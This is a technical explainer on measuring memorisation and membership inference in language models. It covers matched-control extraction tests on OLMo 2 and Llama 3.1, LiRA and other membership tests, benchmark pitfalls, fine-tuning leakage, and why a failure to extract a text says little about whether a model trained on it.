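### The test on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether its greedy output matched the next 10 or 50 tokens.

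| Length of suffix | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the lowest false-positive rate that the controls can guarantee for this test. It equals the number of reproduced controls plus one, divided by 5,001. For 10-token suffixes, about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could come from predictability alone, but the comparison can't be used to tell which reproduced members were merely predictable. For 50-token suffixes, the floor is 0.04% because one control was reproduced. That control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so it was really a member.

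Cooper and colleagues also computed the probability of each suffix under top-40 sampling and set the threshold to give a false-positive rate of 0.1%. To pass, a 10-token suffix needs a probability above 95%, because the model predicts some of the controls almost perfectly. A 50-token suffix needs only about 0.0009%, or an average of roughly 79% per token.

The estimate of how much the model memorised is the share of members above the threshold minus the guaranteed false-positive rate. This is 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. The longer suffixes produce far fewer exact matches under greedy decoding but identify more than twice as many members at the same false-positive rate. About 97% of the members still fall below the threshold.

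Another 11 of the 5,000 controls turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. These controls make the test stricter, because a memorised control can score very high and raise the threshold. At the strictest setting, where a candidate must beat every control, removing all 12 raised the estimate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The controls also help to separate memorisation from general skill when comparing models of different sizes. A larger model predicts all text better, including the controls, so its threshold adjusts too. At a false-positive rate of 1%, and with sampling from the full vocabulary, the estimate was 7.62% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 9.08% for the 13-billion-parameter one and 11.38% for the 32-billion-parameter one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two larger models had nearly the same estimate, 3.7%.

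### The test on whole books

An author usually cares about one book, which is not a random sample. For this case, Cooper and colleagues use what they call a census, scoring every overlapping 50-token suffix in the book, as in the 2025 study of books. They compare the scores with scores from a control book that the same author published after the model's training cutoff. The threshold is the highest score in the control book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

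A new book can contain old text. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and one memorised line could raise the threshold to nearly 1. The researchers therefore traced the highest-scoring passages in each control book and removed those they could confirm came from earlier sources.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, which was part of the model's training data. The last two columns show each book's coverage at the threshold and at a value 100,000 times higher.

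| Book | Control book | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share above 100,000 × threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10<sup>-21</sup> | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10<sup>-27</sup> | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10<sup>-24</sup> | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10<sup>-24</sup> | almost none | not reported |

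These thresholds are extremely low, but a 50-token suffix has a joint probability of only about 10<sup>-21</sup> even when its tokens average 38% each. No suffix in the cleaned version of *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability than that, but suffixes covering more than two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. By comparison, the 0.1% threshold in the 2025 study of books was a very cautious test of memorisation and must have missed a lot of memorised text.

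*Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, had only one suffix above its threshold, and its scores were otherwise indistinguishable from those of the control book. Yet Llama 3.1 70B was trained on both this novel and *The Da Vinci Code*. If the model's training data were secret, Finder would have found nothing in these results to support a complaint.

The census doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate. Neighbouring suffixes share most of their text, so they aren't independent draws, and the threshold is only the highest score in one control book. A different control book would give a different threshold. However, the last column shows that most of the text above the threshold would stay above it even if the threshold were raised by a factor of 100,000.

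### Memorised is not the same as extractable

A suffix with a probability of 10<sup>-21</sup> would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> tries to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand tries per second, this is nearly seven times the age of the universe. It makes little sense to call such text extractable, even if the model has clearly memorised it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that a text counts as **extractably memorised** only if it meets two conditions:

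1. **It is memorised:** its score exceeds the threshold set by matched controls.
2. **It is realistically reproducible:** a fixed procedure produces it within a stated number of queries, with a stated probability of success.

If an extractor is allowed 100,000 queries and must have a 95% chance of success, a suffix needs a probability of at least about 0.003% per query. Such suffixes cover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code*, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ. The other 56% or so of the book that lies above the matched threshold is memorised, but nobody could realistically obtain it by sampling from these prompts.

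The result depends on the number of queries and the method. Cooper and colleagues also used beam search, which took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples per prompt. It returned 800 continuations for each prompt, and those that matched the book exactly covered 10.4% of it. Some of these were so improbable that 100,000 random samples would probably have missed them.

Reproducing a text is evidence of training if the model needs far fewer tries than it would for similar text that was not in the training data. For the most strongly memorised passages, the difference is many orders of magnitude. The definition therefore also accounts for the common objection that a model can produce nearly any string, including one that nobody has ever written, if it runs for long enough.

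### When good controls do not exist

Arthur Conan Doyle is dead, so there can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by him to serve as a matched control for the existing ones. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other mysteries that were not in the model's training data, or a broad range of new English prose, and stating clearly which comparison supports the claim. These substitutes support a weaker claim, because Conan Doyle's style may be easier or harder for the model to predict than theirs.

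Controls can fail in two main ways. Some may have been in the training data without the tester knowing, which makes the test too strict, as in the Wikipedia experiment. Controls may also be harder to predict than the candidate, which sets the threshold too low and makes the test too lenient. The second problem is more dangerous for anyone making an accusation, and it is hard to rule out when all the controls are newer than the candidates. Zhang and colleagues reject such controls as a basis for proving training use, since newer articles may cover different events and topics or differ in style.

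The two novels also differ in how much had been written about them when Meta collected its training data. The web was full of reviews, summaries and discussions of *The Da Vinci Code*, but had none of *The Secret of Secrets*, which appeared in 2025. A model trained only on these discussions would learn the older novel's characters and plot, and could predict its sentences somewhat better than those of the newer one. Part of the 68.5% may reflect this. The two novels belong to the same series, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

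A poorly matched control book matters more when a suffix's probability is close to the threshold. A 50-token suffix with a probability of 10% is 20 orders of magnitude above the threshold for *The Da Vinci Code*, and no plausible change of control book would raise the threshold that far. A suffix at 10<sup>-20</sup> also passes, but a slightly more predictable control book could have raised the threshold enough for it to fail.

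## How well do membership tests work on arbitrary text?

In the matched-control experiment on Wikipedia, about 97% of the members fell below the threshold for memorisation. A general membership test has to classify those texts too. Researchers have proposed many tests that look for weaker evidence of training than a reproduced passage, but on ordinary training data the best of them do only moderately better than guessing.

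### How the tests score a text

**Loss thresholding** is the simplest test. It calls a text a member if the model's average loss on it is low, or equivalently if this score is high:

$$\text{score}_{\text{loss}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

As in the GPT-2 attack, the weakness of this score is that some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Most other tests, including the zlib score, try to correct for this.

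**Min-K%**, which Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. If *E<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the set of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|E_k(x)|}\sum_{x_i\in E_k(x)}\log\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Min-K% is based on the idea that a new text usually contains a few words the model didn't expect, such as an unusual name, and that training on the text makes those words less surprising. Suppose one text of ten tokens has eight log-probabilities of −1 and two of −9, and another has ten of −2.6. Both average −2.6, so loss thresholding can't separate them. With *k* = 20, Min-K% averages only the lowest two values in each text. The first text scores −9 and the second −2.6, so Min-K% rates the second as much more likely to be a member.

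The neighbourhood test compares a model's loss on a text with its loss on copies in which a few words have been changed. If the loss is much lower on the original, the model may have memorised its exact wording. Other tests put a second text before the one being tested and measure how the loss on the tested text changes. Others show the model several versions of a passage and ask it to pick the original.

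All of these need only the target model. The likelihood-ratio attack, or **LiRA**, needs many more, because it estimates what the loss on a particular text would be with and without training on that text. It has four steps:

1. Collect a large pool of texts like those in the target's training data. Train many reference models in the same way as the target, each on a random half of the pool. About half of the reference models will then have trained on any given text *x*.
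2. Measure the loss of every reference model on *x*.
3. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on *x*, and another to the losses of those that did not. Call their densities *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub>.
4. Measure the target model's loss *s* on *x* and compare how well the two curves explain it:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(s\mid x)}{p_{\text{out}}(s\mid x)}$$

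Suppose the reference models that trained on a blog post have an average loss of 2.90 on it, the others average 2.95, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.88, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5 in favour of membership. This is weak evidence, because a model that never saw the post could easily have the same loss. For a heavily memorised page, the averages might be 0.5 and 2.95, and a target loss near 0.5 would be conclusive evidence of membership.

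LiRA removes the problem that some texts are easier to predict than others, because it compares a model's score on a text only with other models' scores on the same text. Like the counterfactual memorisation studies, it uses one group of models trained with the text and another trained without it, but it classifies the text for one new model instead of averaging over many. Outsiders can rarely run it on a commercial model, because they would need to know the developer's training method, have similar data and pay for dozens of training runs. Researchers mainly use it to find out how much signal a membership test could detect.

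### Why early tests seemed to work

Tests such as Min-K% at first appeared quite successful, with reported AUCs of around 0.8. To measure them, researchers needed texts that were certainly members and others that certainly were not, and dates were the easiest way to get both. WikiMIA, a benchmark introduced with Min-K%, takes its members from Wikipedia text written before 2017 and its non-members from text written after 2023. The labels are correct because no model can have trained on an article that didn't exist yet.

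In early 2024, *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* compared members and non-members from the same source instead. It tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters on the Pile, taking members from the part the models had trained on and non-members from the part the Pile's creators had held out. In most settings, the membership tests barely beat random guessing.

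Das, Zhang and Tramèr explained the difference later that year in *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models*. They trained classifiers on the texts alone, without querying the target model. As Braun (2026) recounts in *Excess Separability*, these blind classifiers reached high AUCs on WikiMIA and several other popular benchmarks, because splitting texts by date also splits them by topic and style. For example, an article that mentions an event in 2023 is easy to recognise as recent. Recognising recent text does not help a novelist find out whether a developer used their 2012 book.

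A high score on such a benchmark therefore reflects both a trace of training in the model and a difference between two collections of text. Braun gives a later example, a test by Liu and colleagues that uses the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. It had an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. The same method was tried on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on part of a dataset, so that members and non-members came from one source. There its AUC was 0.540 for texts with one copy in the training data and 0.519 for texts with two. Both are close to the 0.5 expected by chance, though the two experiments used different models, so dates may not account for the whole drop.

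Braun then tried to improve the method by subtracting the part of the separation that comes from surface differences between the texts. In six checks on real models, the corrected version found no contamination, even in models that had certainly trained on the texts. One result initially looked significant, but its *p*-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction. Access to a model's internal values has not so far made membership much easier to detect.

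### What the strongest test can find

The near-chance results on the Pile may have arisen because training leaves almost no trace of a typical text, or because the tests were too crude to detect the trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to settle this by running LiRA on a far larger scale than anyone had before. NeurIPS lists the study as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

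The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The training texts came from C4, and the largest training sets contained 50 million texts from a pool of 100 million. Earlier work with reference models had used fewer than 100,000 texts. Members and non-members were random halves of the same pool, so a test could not exploit differences in date or style.

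Most of the experiments used 128 reference models. More would hardly have helped, since going from 1 to 8 raised the AUC by 13.3%, but going from 128 to 256 raised it by only 0.2%. The table shows results for models that went through their training data once, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that comes from a well-known rule for getting the best model out of a fixed computing budget.

| Parameters | AUC of LiRA |
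|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than guessing at every size, so the earlier failure was partly due to the tests themselves. But its AUC never reached 0.7. If member and non-member scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.70 would find about 6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

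Hayes and colleagues expected the AUC to stay roughly constant, since the amount of data grew in step with the models, and they can't fully explain why it fluctuates. When they trained every model on about 8.3 million texts, the true-positive rate rose steadily with model size. A bigger model leaks more about the same data, but developers usually train bigger models on more data as well.

Repeating the data had a clearer effect. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full training set. Training a model of the same design for two passes over half of the data, which kept the number of training tokens the same, raised the AUC to 0.744. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

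These figures are a reasonable guide to the most that weaker tests could achieve in the same setting, but they aren't a proven limit, because a better test than LiRA may exist. In the same experiments, LiRA's AUC was 0.678 when it used the loss and only 0.576 when it used the model's raw output values. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters might also behave differently, but training 128 of them to find out would be too expensive for anyone.

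### Decisions that change with the training run

A patient or a novelist is interested in one text, but an AUC averages over many. Hayes and colleagues therefore checked whether the decision about a single text would change if the developer repeated the training. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which determines the order in which the model sees the texts. They then ran LiRA on every copy with the same set of reference models.

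The averages were very stable, with an AUC of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007 across the copies. The decisions on individual texts were not. The researchers measured this with the flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen copies lead to different decisions about a text. If the test calls the text a member for a share θ of the copies, then

$$\text{flip rate}=2\,\theta\,(1-\theta)$$

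The flip rate is 0 if all copies agree and 0.5 if they are evenly split. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the decisions on 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. For 39.8% of the members the flip rate was at least 0.4, so the test called each of them a member for between 28% and 72% of the copies. The experiment was relatively favourable to the test, because a model of this size would normally have trained on about 15 million texts.

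Many correct answers were therefore partly luck. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the true positives came from texts with coin-flip decisions, and 42% from texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the test gives no reliable knowledge about membership for such texts. This seems too strong for positive answers. Only 0.2% of non-members had a flip rate of at least 0.4 in the 2% test, so the test seldom flagged a non-member in close to half of the runs, and a positive answer is still evidence of membership. A negative answer is very weak evidence, since a different shuffle of the same data could easily reverse it.

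The order of training probably explains some of the flips. In a related experiment, LiRA detected texts from the end of training more often than texts from the beginning, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that models forget texts inserted early. A text may therefore be detectable in a run where it comes late but not in one where it comes early. Longer texts also tended to be easier to detect.

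### Matched data from a fully open model

Hayes and colleagues had to train their own models to control the data. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used four existing OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, whose developers had published all of the training data. It compared 15 tests that need no labelled examples with 3 that learn from texts whose membership is known.

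The benchmark covers nine kinds of data from three stages of training. Pre-training uses most of the data, mainly web pages, papers and code. Mid-training continues with a smaller amount of selected material, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. For each kind of data, the researchers took non-members from the same source as the members. They split each candidate non-member into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and rejected it if 20% or more of these runs occurred anywhere in the training data. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.31%.

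They then searched the training data for a set of members that matched the non-members in word frequencies, total length and, where available, date and quality. To check the match, they trained a blind classifier on word counts. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of data, so if a membership test can separate the two sets, differences in vocabulary are unlikely to be the reason.

The table shows the AUC of nine of the tests, averaged over the four models. It lists loss thresholding under perplexity, which ranks texts in the same order.

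| Test | Pre-training | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| DC-PDD (adjusts for how common each token is) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| PAC (compares with altered copies of the text) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
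| Min-K%++ (a later variant of Min-K%) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| DCQ (multiple-choice quiz) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| ReCaLL (puts a known non-member first) | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest tests in the comparison, had the best overall AUC, 0.68. On pre-training data, where most books, articles and web pages end up, it reached only 0.59, and no test exceeded 0.61. The ranking of the leading tests is uncertain because some kinds of data have only about 150 members and 150 non-members, which gives a single AUC a standard error of roughly 0.03.

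The benchmark may even slightly overstate how well the tests work. Real non-members often share phrases with the training data, and the filter removed the ones that shared the most. Shi and colleagues needed this filter to be sure that the non-members were absent from the training data, but someone testing an arbitrary text has no such filter.

Training a classifier on labelled examples hardly improved the results. The best of the three methods also scored 0.68 when its examples came from the same kind of data as the test texts. Its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers trained it on the other eight kinds of data, so it had mostly learned features of particular datasets. Another method's score fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

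The tests worked better on larger models, but the gain was small above 13 billion parameters. The average AUC of the 15 unsupervised tests rose from 0.56 for the smallest model to 0.60 for the one with 13 billion parameters and 0.61 for the one with 32 billion.

### Curated mathematics is an exception

The high mid-training figures come mainly from mathematics problems. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems that researchers wrote for training and testing models. Tests with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.88 on GSM8K problems and 0.90 on a version with worked solutions. On the newer OLMo 3 models, the five best tests averaged 0.97 at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at 32 billion, which is almost perfect separation.

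Mathematical content alone doesn't explain this. The same tests averaged 0.57 on mathematical web pages and 0.61 on questions from a mathematics forum. Removing the three curated mathematics sets shrank the gap between the best and worst training stages from 0.17 to 0.06.

The number of exact copies doesn't explain it either. The tested web pages occurred nine times on average in the training data and had an AUC of 0.62, while a set of harder mathematics problems with solutions occurred about 1.5 times and had an AUC of 0.74. One possible reason is that collections for teaching mathematics often include reworded versions of the same problems, which would act as near-duplicates but not be counted as exact copies.

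A developer who wants to know whether a model was trained on GSM8K can therefore get a fairly dependable answer. This is little evidence that membership tests work on novels or news articles.

The oddest result, also in mathematics, came from ReCaLL, which assumes that an unrelated text in front of the candidate disturbs the model more if the candidate is a member. On GSM8K its AUC was 0.10, so it ranked non-members above members about 90% of the time. The problems all have the same rigid format, and Shi and colleagues suggest that the model used the text in front as a worked example, which helped it predict the members. Reversing the score would correct the ranking, but only someone with labelled texts could know to do it.

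### How much a mismatch can distort the result

Shi and colleagues also built a second version of the benchmark with the same models and non-members, but they picked the members at random from the training data and no longer matched them to the non-members by date, quality or vocabulary. The AUC of each test they compared changed significantly on three to six of the seven kinds of data.

The mismatch changed AUC in an unpredictable direction. On mathematical web pages, it raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31, to well below chance. The largest change, also on mathematical web pages, was a rise of 0.42 for EM-MIA, a more elaborate recent test. Results from the mismatched pages alone would make EM-MIA look like one of the best tests available, but its overall AUC on the matched data is only 0.57.

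The same problem affects someone testing a single text. They need scores from comparable non-members to choose a threshold, and a small difference in date or vocabulary can shift those scores by more than membership does. A test would still detect a heavily memorised passage if the non-members were poorly matched, but it would not reliably detect a typical member.

### Do newer tests do better?

New tests continue to report improvements. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, start from the observation that a low loss means less when the model had only one plausible option. For each token they compute the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high if the probability is spread over many tokens and low if it is concentrated on a few. Their score subtracts a multiple of the average entropy *H*(*x*) from the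 average loss *L*(*x*):

$$C(x)=L(x)-\lambda H(x)$$

A lower value suggests membership. If two texts have the same loss, the one on which the model was less certain gets the lower value, because the model predicted it better than its uncertainty would suggest. The final version counts each token only the first time it occurs in the text, because repetition also makes tokens easier to predict.

Ke and colleagues report an average AUC up to 3.5% higher than that of earlier tests. Their main comparison uses WikiMIA and StackMIA, a similar benchmark of posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Shi and colleagues list both as split by date, with members from before 2017 and non-members from after 2023. The correction for entropy is sensible and may well help on matched data too, but an improvement of this size on date-split data is weak evidence that it does, given how much a mismatch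 changed every test's results in the OLMo 2 experiments.

### Why the average trace is so faint

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* attributes its near-chance results to two causes. One is that the models train on a huge dataset with few passes over it. Each text contributes to only one or a few of a very large number of updates, and later updates can undo its effect. Experiments by Hayes and colleagues support this, since a second pass over half as much data raised the AUC considerably.

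Ke and colleagues give a mathematical version of the argument. Suppose that a model trains on *N* documents drawn from some population. Under certain smoothness conditions, the expected difference between its loss on a new document and its loss on a training document satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss gap}]\ge\frac{\sigma^2}{2LN}-\varepsilon$$

Here σ² measures how much the training update to the best possible model would vary from document to document, *L* is an upper limit on the curvature of the training loss, and ε is how far training falls short of the best fit to the data. Doubling the number of documents halves the first term. The formula is a lower bound, so the real gap may be larger, but for a dataset of billions of documents the guaranteed gap is almost zero.

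The other cause is overlap between members and non-members. A news report that the developer never collected may quote the same press release as ten reports in the training data. The model then predicts the uncollected report well too, which narrows the difference that a test relies on. The same paper also found that the tests react strongly to small edits, so they may classify a slightly altered member as a non-member, even though the altered text could reveal the same private information.

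A third explanation is that a model can store only a limited amount of information about individual texts. *How much do language models memorize?* estimates the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Wei and colleagues trained their larger models, which had 8 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens, or 62.5 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model has about 0.06 bits of capacity per token, even if it uses all of its capacity to store training text. A typical loss of 3.0 nats per token is about 4.3 bits. Storing 50 such tokens exactly therefore takes around 216 bits, while an even share of the capacity would provide about 3.

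The capacity argument explains why a model can store only a small part of its training data word for word. It is less conclusive about membership, because a few bits about each document might be enough to answer a yes-or-no question, if the test could separate them from the ordinary variation between training runs. But a model doesn't divide its capacity evenly. It uses far more than an equal share on texts with many copies, which leaves less than the average for a typical text with one copy.

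### Fine-tuned models leak more

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a hospital's own patient letters. The dataset is small, the model often goes through it several times, and little or no later training follows, so most of the reasons a text would leave only a faint trace no longer apply. If the original model is public, it is also an excellent reference model, because it shows how well the same model predicted the text before fine-tuning.

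Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 educational texts in three passes. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on these texts (the members) and 0.331 on new texts from the same source (the non-members). Most of the improvement came from learning the subject and style, and only the remaining 0.062 per token distinguished members from non-members.

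An average can easily hide the small difference between members and non-members. If fine-tuning lowers the loss on one technical term by 8, that raises the average improvement over a 100-token text by 0.08, which is more than that difference. Such terms are common across the subject, so they occur as often in new texts as in the training texts.

Chen and colleagues therefore limit the influence of any one word. Their test moves a short window along the text and compares the two models' losses on the tokens inside it. If the fine-tuned model does better, the window counts as one vote for membership, however large the improvement. With a window of *w* tokens, the score is the share of windows that vote for membership:

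$$\text{score}_w(x)=\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-w+1}\mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+w-1}\left(\ell_j^{\text{ref}}-\ell_j^{\text{target}}\right)>0\right]$$

Here ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> is a model's loss on token *j*, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The test combines the scores for several window lengths.

The test's average AUC across eleven datasets was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best of thirteen earlier tests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of the members, while the best earlier test found 5.2%. This is a risk for the people whose records it finds, but if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, about 87% of the positives at that false-positive rate are false.

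The trace in these models also looked different from a memorised passage, because the tokens with unusually large differences between the two models were scattered almost at random through the text instead of forming long runs. Some of the most useful evidence came from tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the original did. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes many other words less likely, and this effect was weaker for words in the training texts.

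Some datasets from the later stages of training are less exposed. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, the better tests had AUCs of only about 0.6 on the conversations used to train OLMo 2 to follow instructions, and were at chance on the data used to train it on which of two answers people prefer. Those tests didn't use the model from before post-training as a reference, so they may have missed part of the signal.

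## Why does extraction not give a membership test for every text?

To use extraction as a membership test, a tester gives the model the beginning of a text and calls the text a member of the training data if the model continues it word for word. This works well enough when the model does continue the text, because a reproduced passage is much firmer evidence than a slightly low loss. But the model doesn't reproduce most members, so when it fails to continue a text, the tester learns very little about whether the text is a member.

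### What a success and a failure are worth

The Wikipedia experiment on OLMo 2 32B supplies the rates for working this out. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model reproduced the next 50 for 0.74% of the members, and the matched controls put the false-positive rate at 0.04%. Bayes' rule turns these rates into a probability of membership. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the text is a member divided by the probability that it is not:

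$$\text{odds after a success}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

$$\text{odds after a failure}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{1-\text{TPR}}{1-\text{FPR}}$$

A success multiplies the odds by 0.0074/0.0004, or 18.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.9926/0.9996, or about 0.993. The table shows how each result changes four starting probabilities.

| Probability of membership before the test | After a success | After a failure |
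|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 67.3% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 15.7% | 0.99% |

If a text has a 50% chance of being in the training data, extracting it is strong evidence that it was, but failing to extract it changes that probability very little. The probability after a successful extraction depends heavily on the starting probability. Jebreel (2026) objects that evaluations usually assume even odds, although training members are usually a small part of a larger population.

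The success column is probably too pessimistic, because its false-positive rate of 0.04% is a cautious figure based on one reproduced control that turned out to be a member. With a rate of 0.02%, a success would raise a 50% probability of membership to about 97%. The failure column barely depends on this rate. Even if the model never reproduced a non-member, a failure would lower the probability only from 50% to 49.8%, because the model also fails to reproduce more than 99% of members.

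A test that answers only yes or no has an AUC of

$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

since most pairs of a member and a non-member get the same answer, and a tie counts as half. For these rates the AUC is about 0.504, barely above chance.

Failures to extract different passages of a text can't simply be multiplied together as evidence of non-membership, because they are not independent. If they were, a bit over 300 failures would lower the probability of membership from 50% to 10%, and a thousand would lower it below 0.1%. Llama 3.1 70B trained on the thriller *Killer Instinct*, yet all but one of the book's thousands of overlapping passages fell below the threshold set by a control book. Treating those failures as independent would have made it seem almost certain that the model had not trained on the book.

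If nearly every model that trains on a text can reproduce it, a failure to extract the text is useful evidence that a model did not train on it. Suppose 95% of the models that trained on a certain licence could recite it, and no other model could. A failure would then lower the probability that a model had trained on the licence from 50% to about 5%. However, the tester would need to know the 95% rate in advance and could not get it from the model under test. For an obscure novel or a private letter, the OLMo 2 rate is a more realistic guide, but even that may be too high, because it is an average over Wikipedia, which many websites copy.

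### The attacker picks the samples

Extraction studies also look more successful than membership tests because the attacker chooses which samples to report. In the GPT-2 attack, the researchers generated 200,000 samples by prompting the model with web-page prefixes, ranked them by zlib score, and picked 100 from the top 1,000. Of those 100, 67 contained memorised text. The researchers could ignore the 99.5% of samples outside the top 1,000, but a membership test has to give an answer for any text it is given, whatever its score.

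The pool of GPT-2 output favoured extraction even before the ranking. Kandpal and colleagues found that models generate repeated text far more often than its number of copies would suggest, so heavily repeated passages should have been far more common in GPT-2's output than in its training data. GPT-2 had made up most of the rest of the pool, whereas the non-members in a membership test are usually texts that people wrote.

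The same score is weak on ordinary text, with an AUC of 0.59 on the pre-training data of the OLMo 2 models. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) measured about 0.61 on two small Pythia models, with members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set. A classifier that never queried the model reached 0.65 on the same texts, so some of the 0.61 may come from differences in wording between members and non-members.

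The 67% is a precision for the top of one ranking, and the 0.61 is an AUC, which covers every threshold, so the two are compatible. Suppose that the scores of members and non-members follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.61. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test would find only about 2.7% of the members. If half the texts were members, its precision would still be about 73%, which is higher than the zlib score's precision on GPT-2. If one text in ten were a member, the precision would fall to about 23%.

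This arithmetic makes the GPT-2 result look weaker than it was, since memorised text probably made up much less than half of the pool. The zlib score separated the two groups there because the positives were passages that GPT-2 predicted almost perfectly. Most training texts are not predicted that well.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* gives a cleaner example of how much the choice of samples matters. The researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 sequences from its training data, generated 20 possible continuations for each, and kept the most probable one. About half of the continuations they kept were exactly right. They then tested whether membership scores could tell the right continuations from the wrong ones. The table compares the scores' AUCs on this task with their AUCs on OLMo 2's pre-training data, where the task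 was to tell members from matched non-members.

| Score | Right or wrong continuation (GPT-Neo) | Member or non-member (OLMo 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| zlib | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Min-K% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The models and texts differ, so the exact gaps mean little, but three of the four scores go from useful to nearly useless. The best score in the GPT-Neo experiment compares how well the model predicts a continuation with and without the true opening, and it reached an AUC of 0.88. All 1,000 openings came from members, and the benchmark uses sequences chosen to be fairly easy to extract. The result therefore means that an attacker who already has the opening of a training text can often tell whether the model has finished it correctly. It provides little information about a text that may never have been in the data.

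### Samples that only one attack finds

One might still expect the two attacks to agree on which texts are most exposed, so that extraction would at least find the members that are easiest to identify. They need not agree, because they depend on different quantities. Extraction depends on how probable the text is under the model. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, depends on how much that probability would change if the model had not trained on this particular text. Here are two passages of 50 tokens, with invented numbers:

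| | Licence on thousands of pages | Post on one obscure blog |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, models that trained on this copy | 0.02 | 2.90 |
| Loss per token, models that did not | 0.02 | 3.10 |
| Probability of the whole passage | 37% | about 10<sup>-63</sup> |
| LiRA's likelihood ratio | 1 | about 3,000 |

The last row assumes that the losses in each group have a standard deviation of 0.05 and that the target model's loss equals the average for models that trained on the copy. Anyone can extract the licence, but LiRA can't show whether the model trained on this copy, because models trained without it still trained on thousands of others. Training on the blog post has an unusually clear effect on the model's loss, but nobody will ever see the model generate the post.

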